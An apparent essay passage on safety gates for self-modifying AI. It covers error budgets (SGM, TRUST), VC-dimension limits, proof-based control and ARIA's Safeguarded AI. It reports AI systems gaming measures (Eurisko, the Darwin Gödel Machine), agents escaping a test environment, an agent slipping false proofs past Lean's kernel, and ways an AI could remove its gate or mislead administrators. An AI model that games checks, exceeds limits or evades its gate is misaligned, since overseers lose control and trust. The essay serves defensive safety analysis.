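Lenat tried Eurisko on Traveller, a role-playing game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how Eurisko lowered the Worth of the Energy Gun from 500 to 100, while the Worth of more useful weapons rose towards the maximum of 1,000. Eurisko mutated its fleets at random at first, then detected patterns, such as smaller ships doing better, and turned them into new heuristics. Another slot, My Creator, recorded where each concept came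 from. At first, every record listed Lenat, but as Eurisko played, more and more records listed a heuristic instead.

LessWrong's entry on Eurisko mentions a heuristic that listed itself as the creator of useful heuristics it hadn't discovered, which would make the program use it more often. Measuring the worth of those heuristics more carefully would not have exposed the false credit, because they were useful. The fault was that a heuristic could edit the records that determined its own credit. A library that accepted only derived statements would have kept the false entry out, because the entry didn't follow from anything.

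Lenat left Eurisko running at night and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising heuristics or adding new heuristics. When one of its fleets won a Traveller tournament, he gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, is a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code and tests the results. It has made large gains on programming benchmarks, but its developers also reported cases of it gaming its measures.

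### A small risk, taken a billion times

Nobody could check a billion changes over breakfast. Yudkowsky's argument that small risks add up is strongest at this scale. With an independent chance p of disaster at each edit, the chance of at least one disaster in n edits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The table applies this to a billion edits. In the last two rows, the risk falls with each edit, and k is the edit's number.

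| Chance of disaster at each edit | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in ten billion | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05/k | 1.07 | 66% |
| 0.05/(k(k + 1)) | under 0.05 | under 5% |

If each change carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of getting through a billion changes without one is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Reducing the risk with each change helps only if it shrinks fast enough. If the risk at the kth change is 0.05/k, the sum of the risks grows without limit as the changes continue, but if it is 0.05/(k(k + 1)), the sum never exceeds 0.05. This is because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel and the sum after n changes is 0.05(1 − 1/(n + 1)).

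One participant in the 2013 debates imagined a person, running as a computer simulation of their brain, who tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes. The participant expected careful human reasoning to fail. The person would end up with very different values, stop functioning, or realise how much confidence each change required and not make a billion of them.

### Whether failures are independent, and whether they last

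A real gate's failures would probably not be independent. Suppose the gate has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a hole, and a gate with the hole lets through one disastrous change in every 1,000 edits. Each edit then has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, as in the top row of the table. But the chance of any disaster in a billion edits is only about 1 in 1,000, because a gate without the hole never lets a disastrous change through.

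This is a good reply to the claim of near-certain failure, but it doesn't make the gate safer on average. The expected number of disasters is still 1,000, all of them in the unlucky case where the AI makes about a million disastrous changes. Proofs share their risks in this way, but tests do so less, because part of each test's error depends on which tasks happened to be chosen, and that part changes with new tasks. The designer could keep it the same by reusing the tasks for every change, but then the AI might learn them.

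Another reply is that errors needn't be permanent. If people notice and reverse 99.9% of the bad changes, the risk of a lasting failure falls from one in a million to one in a billion per change, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one over the whole series. To get that down to 10%, they would have to catch and reverse 99.99%. That might be feasible for changes that make restores slower. But if a change deletes the only copy of the payroll records, reinstalling the old program won't bring them back. A change can also damage the means of correction. If an AI removes the code that reports failures, for example, that edit won't be reported. So the reply works for ordinary mistakes, but the accumulation argument still applies to mistakes that people can't detect or undo.

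### A budget for mistakes

A designer who relies on tests can make the risk shrink, as in the last row of the table, by choosing how strict each test is. Wu and colleagues do this in a revised version of *Statistical Gödel Machines* (SGM). The designer sets a total error budget δ, say 5%, for the AI's lifetime. One way to divide it is to make the final tests strict enough that the kth change to reach one has at most a δ/(k(k + 1)) chance of being accepted if it is no better than the current program.

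The probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ. This holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The AI may also use earlier results to choose its proposals, provided each test remains valid for the change as it stood when the test began.

The test can work like a bet. The gate freezes the new program, draws a restore task at random, and runs both the new and old programs on it. The gate starts with $1 of play money and stakes half of its total on the new program each time. If only the new program restores the file, the total grows by half. If only the old one does, the total halves. If they do equally well, the total stays the same. When the new program is no better than the old one, the game is at best fair, and by a result called Ville's inequality,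 the gate has at most a 1-in-40 chance of ever turning $1 into $40. A gate with a permitted error of 2.5% can therefore accept the change once it has $40. It may check the total after every task and stop as soon as it reaches $40, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

With a budget of 5%, the requirements grow like this:

| Change number | Permitted error | Money needed | Wins in a row that would be enough |
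|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | $40 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | $2,200 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | $20 million | 42 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | $2 × 10¹⁹ | 110 |

The billionth change needs only eleven times as many wins as the first, because each win multiplies the money. Small improvements need far more tasks, because the new program also loses some of them. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks are enough in a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks. If a change raises the success rate by one percentage point, about 236,000 tasks are enough for a 90% chance of accepting it as the first change, and about 1.3 million as the billionth.

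If the AI has a fixed number of tasks for each change, this slow growth eventually stops it from accepting any more. With a stake of half, 100 tasks can turn $1 into at most about $4 × 10¹⁷, so after about 143 million attempts no change could pass, however good. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the permitted errors have a finite sum and there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence for any one change can be, then with probability 1 the AI accepts only finitely many changes.

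In one experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the budget on a program that approximates integrals and could change how finely it divided the range. They knew the true quality of every setting and ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. A gate that accepted any change with a better score on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the trials. SGM accepted none, and the program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. But SGM used about nine times as many tests, and a gate that allowed every change the same 5% error did equally well with slightly fewer tests than SGM.

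In a set of artificial trials, between 3% and 4% of runs had at least one error when the gate used a constant 5% limit, compared with at most 0.2% under SGM. Nearly all the errors SGM prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference. SGM also rejected more real improvements, so its programs ended with lower scores. These results don't strongly support using the budget, but forty rounds may be too few to need one. A constant 5% limit would allow about 50 million mistakes in a billion tests of useless changes.

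Wu and colleagues also used SGM on an image classifier. On 25,000 random draws, the first new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate installed the new version. Another change had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development. In its final test, it was the only version right on 401 draws and the only one wrong on 405, and the gate rejected it.

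These guarantees fail if the AI can edit the test, as Eurisko's heuristics could edit their credit. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to the test data and the record of the spent budget outside the AI's control. Restarting the system must not reset the count of attempts, or every crash would give the AI a new budget. A certificate under the old test also does not authorise a change to the test itself.

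### Limiting the proportion of bad changes

SGM's budget covers the chance of even one mistake. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider this too strict and limit the proportion of mistakes instead. Their gate is called TRUST. Let R be the number of changes it accepts over all the rounds, and let F be the number of those that lower the true score by at least some margin ε. The false evolution rate is the expected value of

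F / max(R, 1),

where the maximum only avoids dividing by zero. The designer chooses ε and an upper limit q for the rate. In the main experiments ε was 10 percentage points, q was 30%, and there were 30 rounds. In each round:

1. The AI proposes a change. A language model reads it, along with the history of earlier rounds, and returns a multiplier, which is higher for changes that look promising.
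2. The gate divides the multiplier by the number of rounds left and spends that fraction of the remaining budget, within set limits. Call the amount c.
3. If the gate has accepted R changes so far, the permitted error for this test is α = c(R + 1), up to a maximum.
4. The gate draws tasks at random and bets, much as SGM does, but against the hypothesis that the new program is worse by ε or more.
5. It accepts the change if its $1 grows to 1/α dollars before the tasks run out.

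If we keep the multiplier at 1 and ignore the limits, each round uses 0.01 of the 0.30 budget. The gate must turn its $1 into $100 to accept a first change, but only into $20 to accept another after it has accepted four.

The standard can fall this way because one bad change adds less to the proportion when there are more good ones. Suppose the gate accepts a bad change after R others. The final number of accepted changes is then at least R + 1, so this one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the proportion. Its chance of acceptance was at most c(R + 1), so multiplying the two gives an expected contribution of at most c. The amounts c add up to at most q. The language model can waste the budget by misjudging changes, but it can't break the guarantee, because it sets the multiplier before the test and can't increase the total.

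The guarantee depends on an assumption about reused tasks. The experiments had only 200 validation tasks, so later changes might suit those particular tasks. TRUST corrects for this by making the bet harder to win on tasks it has probably used before. At the setting Gao and colleagues chose, it assumes that a change that truly loses ten points will still lose at least eight, on average, on reused tasks. An AI that stored the 200 answers would violate this assumption and pass with a perfect score. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size of correction from data, and the size matters in practice. In one of their settings, 23% of the accepted changes were no improvement when they removed the correction, compared with none at three times the usual strength.

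The experiments used agents built on two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents could edit the software around the model, such as its memory and workflow, but not the model itself. Pairing each model with two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark gave six settings, each run five times. The "greedy" gate accepted any change with a higher validation score. PACE, an earlier method, limits the chance of error in each round separately. SGM-H and SGM-B are versions of SGM that use tests for a fixed number of tasks. The table averages the six settings and counts every accepted change that failed to improve the score on separate test tasks, even if it lost less than ten points.

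| Gate | Mean gain in score (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% |
| SGM-H | 2.77 | 0% |
| SGM-B | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% |

TRUST's lead over the greedy gate is small, and the greedy gate scored higher in two of the six settings. Evidently an agent can accept many useless changes and still do well on average over thirty rounds. The two differ more clearly in how far the score fell from its peak during a run, which averaged almost 5 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST. TRUST's error rate is less certain than two decimal places suggest because, judging by the standard errors, all its mistakes came from two of the thirty runs. PACE made even fewer mistakes but gained about two and a half points less.

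The SGM gates accepted almost no changes. With 200 tasks and a permitted error of 2.5%, the kind of test used in SGM-H can accept a change only if the observed gain exceeds 19 points. This kind of test is poorly suited to so few tasks, and the betting test in Wu and colleagues' revision might have done better.

Gao and colleagues prove that TRUST would eventually accept nearly every improvement if the pool and the sample drawn from it both grew, with the sample's share of the pool shrinking toward zero. In the experiments, it accepted only 11% to 21% of improvements. It still had the highest average gain, presumably because a few large improvements account for most of the progress.

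### Losses that the guarantee allows

The measured 2.78% is much better than Gao and colleagues' guarantee that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more. Smaller losses don't count, so an agent that started at 80% and accepted five nine-point losses in a row would fall to 35% with a false evolution rate of zero. TRUST would seldom accept a nine-point loss, but its guarantee doesn't rule it out. Like the drifting scores in Moser and colleagues' example, this decline doesn't require a hostile program. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon with studying it, under the name "bio-creep", in the approval of updates to medical software.

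The rate also doesn't measure how bad a bad change is. If TRUST accepts ten changes and one of them ruins the company, the proportion is 10%, well within the limit. SGM's guarantee is stricter, since it limits the chance of accepting even one change that lowers the expected score. But a disastrous change can raise the expected score. Suppose a new backup program restores 1% more files but wipes the server once in ten million tasks. Since each task is scored from 0 to 1, wiping the server lowers the score no more than one failed restore does. The new program has the higher average score, so accepting it isn't a mistake by SGM's standard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses of this kind.

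The designer could count disasters separately, but that would require far more testing. If a program's chance of disaster is p per task, it completes n tasks without a disaster with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n = 3/p. So it takes three million disaster-free tasks to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a million. To confirm the one-in-ten-billion chance that kept the total risk near 10%, the designer would need thirty billion disaster-free tasks for every change, even if the program ran only one task after each change was installed.

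The error budget is therefore an answer to Yudkowsky's argument only for ordinary losses of performance, where evidence accumulates quickly, and not for the rare, irreversible failures he was worried about. A proof, if somebody could find one, would cover all tasks at once.

### Changes that outgrow the evidence

The gates described so far compare one program with another. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines a different danger: an AI might improve its score by adopting more and more flexible methods until its data can no longer show which of them work.

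The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of prediction rules. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "flag a disk if its vibration exceeds some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because a suitable threshold can flag or pass any single disk, but no threshold can flag the quieter of two disks and pass the louder one. If the AI bases its decision on a polynomial of degree d in the vibration, the VC dimension is d + 1. A family that can label any number of disks in any way can fit every possible set of past failures, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect good predictions about other disks.

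For a self-modifying AI, the relevant family contains every prediction rule it could ever reach through its own changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the AI is guaranteed to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever process generates them, if and only if this whole family has a finite VC dimension. Learning here means coming close, with high probability, to the best rule in the family. An AI that raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever the fit improves may have a good reason for each step, yet it can still lose the guarantee.

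Their remedy is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions:

- The new rule belongs to a family that the designers fixed before seeing the validation data, with a VC dimension of at most K.
- Its error rate on the validation data is lower than the old rule's by at least 2e + τ. Here e is the most by which any rule's measured error rate is likely to differ from its true one, and τ is the improvement that the designers require.

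The margin includes 2e because the new rule might look better than it is by e while the old one looks worse by e. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. The AI can reuse the same validation tasks any number of times because the bound e holds for every rule in the family at once. This solves the problem that TRUST handled with an assumption about familiar tasks. But Wang and colleagues make assumptions of their own, including that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, so a new brand of disk could invalidate the result.

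This condition severely limits how many changes the AI can make. Since e shrinks roughly as the square root of K divided by the number of validation tasks, a family with K = 100 needs on the order of a million tasks to bring e down to 1%. Each accepted change must then lower the measured error rate by more than two percentage points, so the AI can make fewer than fifty changes before there is no error left to remove. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the theorem would usually guarantee nothing about them, but they often predict well on real data. The theorem concerns what an AI can be sure of with any source of data, so an AI that doesn't meet its condition may still learn well from a particular dataset.

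The result means that adding valid methods to a rule library can still make the AI's predictions worse. Suppose the library contains valid methods for fitting polynomials of every degree. Each method correctly finds the best fit to the past data, but nothing in the library stops the AI from using a higher degree than its data can support. The designers would need to check that each method is valid and also limit which methods the AI may use for prediction.

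Wang and colleagues add that their guarantee holds only while the gate stays intact. An AI that optimizes for a higher score has an incentive to relax the cap on K. If it may edit the gate, something must check that each edit preserves the cap, and that check needs protection too. A fixed gate avoids this regress, but Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved it for an AI that protects its own gate.

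## Judging whether the restriction holds against a smarter system

Every gate described so far depends on something the AI can't change, such as a kernel, a list of axioms or a pool of test tasks. People chose these things and judged them good enough. The 2013 critic who called safeguards "inherently risky" doubted that such judgements would be reliable once the AI was smarter than the people making them.

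### A simple checker and a brilliant prover

Greater intelligence helps an AI find proofs, but it can't get an invalid proof past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling advanced AI on this difference. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length, but checking a proof takes one pass through its lines. Their example, a checker for the proof language Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

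Suppose the shortest proof of a theorem is 200 binary symbols long. A blind search might have to try all 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length. A prover that can split the theorem into two parts, each with a proof of 100 symbols, has at most 2 × 2¹⁰⁰ strings to try, which is 2⁹⁹ times fewer. The checker reads 200 symbols either way, so the prover can improve enormously without any change to the checker.

A novice who knows the rules of chess can referee the games of a grandmaster who would beat them. This is a good answer to the claim that people can never restrain something smarter than themselves, as long as the only question is whether a list of lines follows the rules.

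Some theoretical limits on verification threaten this arrangement less than they seem to. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software and rules faces fundamental barriers, and reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for solving every case of an NP-complete problem, but whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a simple program can check. If "yes" means that the system is safe, the gate can leave the search for that evidence to the AI, and the result is mostly a problem for an AI that has to verify itself unaided. If "yes" means that a violation exists, evidence of safety may be long or hard to find.

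Tegmark and Omohundro correctly conclude that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But a proof establishes impossibility only for the system its axioms describe, and the physical machine running the AI, or the building that houses it, may differ from that description.

### The assumptions that remain

A safety theorem about the backup AI depends on many conditions, which designers test by trying to imagine how they could fail. An AI with a reason to get around the gate can do the same, and if it is smarter than the designers, it will probably think of more ways. Because the proof rules out every other way around the gate, the AI can focus all its effort on the conditions.

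| Condition | How it could fail for the backup AI |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs from true axioms. | A kernel bug lets a false theorem through. |
| The specification matches the company's wishes. | The AI keeps every file, in a format that nobody can open. |
| The hardware does what the proof assumes. | Electrical interference changes a stored bit. |
| Administrators approve only what they understand. | A tired administrator approves a change after reading the AI's misleading summary. |
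| The AI can send data only to the backup disks. | A service on the same network forwards whatever it receives. |

The hardware row has precedents. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software were still correct, but the hardware no longer behaved as they assumed. Even without an attack, somebody has to establish that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden defects, because the proof checker can't.

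Engineers who use formal methods are familiar with this gap. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to look for design errors in the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The tool covered every permitted input to the design, but it offered no guarantee about the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor.

A smarter system may find it easiest to get past the restriction through people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they consider it risky to let a small group control anything catastrophic. An administrator who can override the gate has this kind of power over the backups. But without an override, nobody can correct a gate whose specification turns out to be wrong.

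*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" advanced AI is feasible and points out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This seems to answer the objection about physics. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Likewise, the backup AI's safety is more likely to depend on whether its cables are connected correctly than on unsettled questions in physics.

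### Several defences at once

A designer who can't make any one defence perfect may want several. In the 2013 debates, one side argued that independent layers multiply each other's protection, and the other replied that one unforeseen flaw might defeat them all. A commenter on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* similarly warned that it is dangerous to assume that something at least as clever as a clever human can't reach a thing merely because you have closed the holes you know about.

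Both sides are right about different cases. Suppose a proof checker, a set of tests and a human reviewer each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a harmful change. If these failures are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand attempts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, independently of each other, both fail with probability at most 1/n².

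Now suppose there is a 1% chance that all three defences rely on the same incorrect inventory of the company's files. A harmful change then gets through with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. Seven more defences that read the same inventory would bring this down only to 1%.

An intelligent adversary makes it harder to keep defences independent, because it can search for a single change that passes every check. The false Collatz proof, for example, passed two Lean checkers with different bugs. Adding the second checker still made the search harder. A different kind of defence, such as a physical switch that cuts power to the disk-erasing hardware, would probably add more protection than a third checker.

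A defence can also be worth having if it sets off an alarm when it fails. If a harmful change sets off an alarm while passing through the next two layers, the company can stop the AI before it deletes much. The multiplication above doesn't distinguish these failures from silent ones, so it understates the value of alarms. It also overstates the protection from a silent layer that the AI can try to get past a thousand times.

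### Whether the AI would want to leave

An AI could have reason to remove the restriction just to save processing power, as the 2013 critic suggested, even if it had no hostility to its designers. Suppose the gate uses a fifth of the backup AI's processor time. Without the gate, the AI could test 25% more disks. If its goal counts only recoverable files, removing the gate looks like an improvement, just as buying a faster processor would.

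Keeping the AI's goals stable doesn't remove this motive. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues never adopts a successor that would serve its current goal worse, but it can adopt one that serves the same goal without a gate. A gate that accepts only proven changes strengthens the motive, because it must reject some real improvements, and the AI may have good evidence for an improvement that it can't prove.

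One remedy is to reduce what the AI would gain by removing the gate. If the checker runs on its own processor, which the AI couldn't use for anything else, removing it frees no computing time. A faster checker also helps, because removing it would free less time. The gate would still reject some good changes, so the designers would also need a slower way to get those approved.

Another remedy is to limit how much the AI can gain. Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure". The backup AI can fully meet the requirement "keep two copies of every file", but it can always do more to meet "keep as many copies as possible". However, the AI's ordinary task may still be open-ended. And if the AI tries to increase the probability of having two copies, it can nearly always raise it a little, for example from 99.99%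 to 99.999%.

An AI that knows nothing about the outside world might also have no use for freedom. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent, similar to the 2013 proposal, that interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, learn to communicate only about formal statements, and never take an action that meaningfully affected the world, so they expect it to have little potential for seeking power. They suggest training such agents while AI is still below roughly human level, to take over verification work from human experts.

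Much of the safety in this design comes from the system's ignorance and isolation, and less comes from the valid rules. The ignorance may be less complete than it sounds, because computer science literature describes networks, operating systems and security flaws in detail. Current provers often aren't ignorant at all. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped find a bug in Lean's kernel, is a general-purpose model. The backup AI couldn't work under these restrictions, because it has to write to disks and sometimes erase them.

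### A competitor without the restriction

Even if the AI stays within the restriction, its owners may lift the restriction if a rival's unrestricted system works better. One of the main disagreements about provable safety is how much the restriction reduces performance.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the restriction to have little downside. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that this advantage ends after training. A network can discover an algorithm, which AI can then turn into ordinary code that runs just as efficiently and that a checker can verify. On some basic tasks, such as interpolating between data points in a few dimensions, traditional methods already do better than networks.

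In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, takes the opposite view. He is happy to use explicit software where it works better, but he doubts that it will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Somebody would still have to deal with the risks of the systems doing those tasks.

His view looks more plausible for the near future. Engineers can extract simple algorithms from small networks, but there seems to be no published case of anyone turning a large language model into ordinary code that does the same work. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can write out all its own knowledge as code. That could be too late, so they also hope that a second AI could study the first one's network from outside and extract the algorithms.

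Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even if an AI only answers questions, someone can repeatedly ask it for a robot's next command and have the robot carry out each answer. The restriction on the AI still holds, but the combined system acts on the world. A rule library would have the same problem if a customer used its conclusions to control a machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a political answer to unrestricted competitors, a global standard under which powerful hardware would run only code with a proof that it meets agreed requirements. They compare this to the approval of new drugs. An unrestricted competitor would then have no powerful hardware to run on, but only if nearly every manufacturer and government took part. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that solving the technical problems isn't enough unless people adopt the solutions worldwide.

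### Reasoning that lies in learned weights

The 2013 proposal describes a database whose entries a person can read. A neural network also learns ways of reasoning, but they are stored across billions of numerical weights, and a training step changes many of those weights at once. The network has no separate entry for modus ponens or for the scanner shortcut, so a designer has no list from which to delete the invalid methods.

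Verifying a model's weights is far beyond current tools. Hatfield-Dodds calls even a small model of a few billion parameters wildly too large to verify. He adds that a proof that treats the machine's numbers as real numbers would be irrelevant, because the machine doesn't compute with real numbers. The order in which real numbers are added never changes the sum, but in ordinary computer arithmetic it can, because results are rounded. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A network performs billions of such operations, and a proof has to allow for the rounding error in each one.

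Research at Anthropic in 2025 suggests that the reasoning a model writes out can differ a good deal from its computation, so a designer may not be able to rely on checking the text instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

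Another Anthropic paper of that year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in questions and looked at cases where the hints had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so the rates may be different now. Still, a checker that approved every line of such reasoning would often have missed the hint that changed the answer.

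With a rule library, if the backup AI may act only on statements that the kernel has accepted, their truth doesn't depend on whether the written proof reflects how the network found them. A mathematician can likewise discover a theorem in a dream and prove it the next morning. The scheme can therefore filter what current systems submit, as Lean does for AI provers.

People trying to predict what the network will do next can't infer from a thousand valid proofs that it reasons validly when its output isn't checked, or that it has the goals its designers intended. The library offers no protection against outputs that bypass the checker, such as emails to the administrators. An update to the weights could also make the network better at finding proofs and more likely to mislead people, with no sign of the second change in the proofs.

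### Proposals for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs to control machinery as well as programs. Secure hardware would check that an action complied with a formal rule before a drone took off or a processor ran a program. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions. Higher-level rules would determine how anyone could change the lower-level ones.

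They also argue that nothing weaker would be enough, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, any statement that is true in every case permitted by some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

This reasoning is correct for a fully described computer, since somebody could in principle check every state. But a device with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible states. A safety property can have a proof that nobody ever finds, and then there is no violation for the AI to find. So the argument gives a reason to want proofs, especially against a clever opponent, but it doesn't show that every system without a known proof is unsafe.

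Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of designs called "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the backup AI, it would cover disks, networks and administrators.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as a limit on the chance of losing a file.
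- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

The guarantee could be a complete proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or the result of a search that has covered a known share of the possible cases. Ordinary testing and expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour don't qualify, because they can miss serious failures and give no measure of what they missed.

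The paper allows for mistakes in the world model with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For example, if the model of the backup system has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given night, a proof that covers 365 nights justifies only about 69% confidence in a safe year. This error chance, ε, must also account for the AI's own behaviour. A model may be wrong about only one situation in a million, but an AI that benefits from the mistakes could steer towards those situations every night.

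People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, without assigning each a probability. The backup AI's designers could assume that an administrator might type any command at any time and prove that the files survive. This is much easier than predicting what the administrator will type. But the designers can't prove that the files survive if the set includes smashing every disk, and excluding that behaviour means making an assumption about what people will do.

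Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world well enough to guard against it.

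The reply about explicitness is the better one. When the designers write down that a service on the network can only receive files, an outsider can read the claim and object. The other reply assumes that an AI's knowledge can be turned into a model that people understand and trust. It also overlooks that an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while the designers need a model that covers every plan.

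The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine laboratory machines that won't make a biological design without a proof that it is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds describes this as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a more modest near-term example, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is far more realistic because the designers can list the pathogens, but it doesn't protect against a new one. A designer of the backup AI faces the same choice between "never erase these folders" and "never harm the company".

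### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann, another of his co-authors, now directs it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised statement of the programme's aims, Ammann writes that the original version of early 2024 set out to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields.

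According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, in late 2025 the agency moved away from its plans for "Technical Area 2", the programme's machine-learning part, and expanded "Technical Area 1", which develops the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. The agency wants to turn these tools into open infrastructure and expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

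ARIA (2025) gave its reasons that November. The programme needs results sooner if AI is going to change society sooner than expected, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in other fields. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on the internet, and AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks on them. An earlier American military research programme had shown that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure, and AI may make verification faster and cheaper. ARIA still invites applications, but it expects to fund only a few projects through its open call.

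This change of direction is sensible, and it fits the critics' view of where proofs work. Cybersecurity deals largely with software and hardware that people designed, and a requirement such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials" is fairly easy to write down. Such work would make the systems around a self-modifying AI more secure, including the network that the backup AI might try to use, but it wouldn't establish that the AI's changes to itself are good.

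### What the events of 2026 show

Capable AI agents have now bypassed limits people set for them. In the table of conditions above, the agents' escape during the Hugging Face attack belongs in the row about output channels, and the false proofs that an OpenAI agent got past Lean's kernel belong in the row about the checker.

Neither case required an AI smarter than everyone who had worked on the system. Tegmark and Omohundro treat the abilities of existing AI as a lower limit on those of future opponents. By that standard, designers should already expect an AI to find an overlooked channel or a bug in a checker, even if it is not superintelligent.

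The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that a formally checked gate would fail, because the agents escaped from a test environment rather than getting a bad self-modification approved. A gate that checked only changes to the agents' code would not have applied, since the agents could use the package registry without changing their code. A proof about the network would have been only as reliable as its description of the registry, but writing that description would at least have made people consider what the registry could send.

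The Lean case is closer to a test of such a gate, and it supports both sides. The AI succeeded, but it did so during testing, and OpenAI reported the results. An AI that wanted to use a bug to get a change approved would have kept the bug secret.

These cases also don't show how often gates fail, because people hear only about attempts that succeeded and were noticed. Nobody has published a count of how often agents tried and gave up, or succeeded without leaving a trace. A designer can reasonably conclude from the cases that such failures happen, and should look for them before the AI does.

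### Questions for an assessor

Someone who has to approve a self-modifying system with a rule library could begin with these questions:

- What exactly does the proof establish? The assessor should ask several people, and a separate AI, to invent a harmful change that satisfies the specification.
- Which statements about hardware, networks and people does the proof assume? For each one, how would anybody find out that it had become false?
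- What can the system do without passing through the gate? This includes sending messages, asking other programs to act and choosing which problems to work on.
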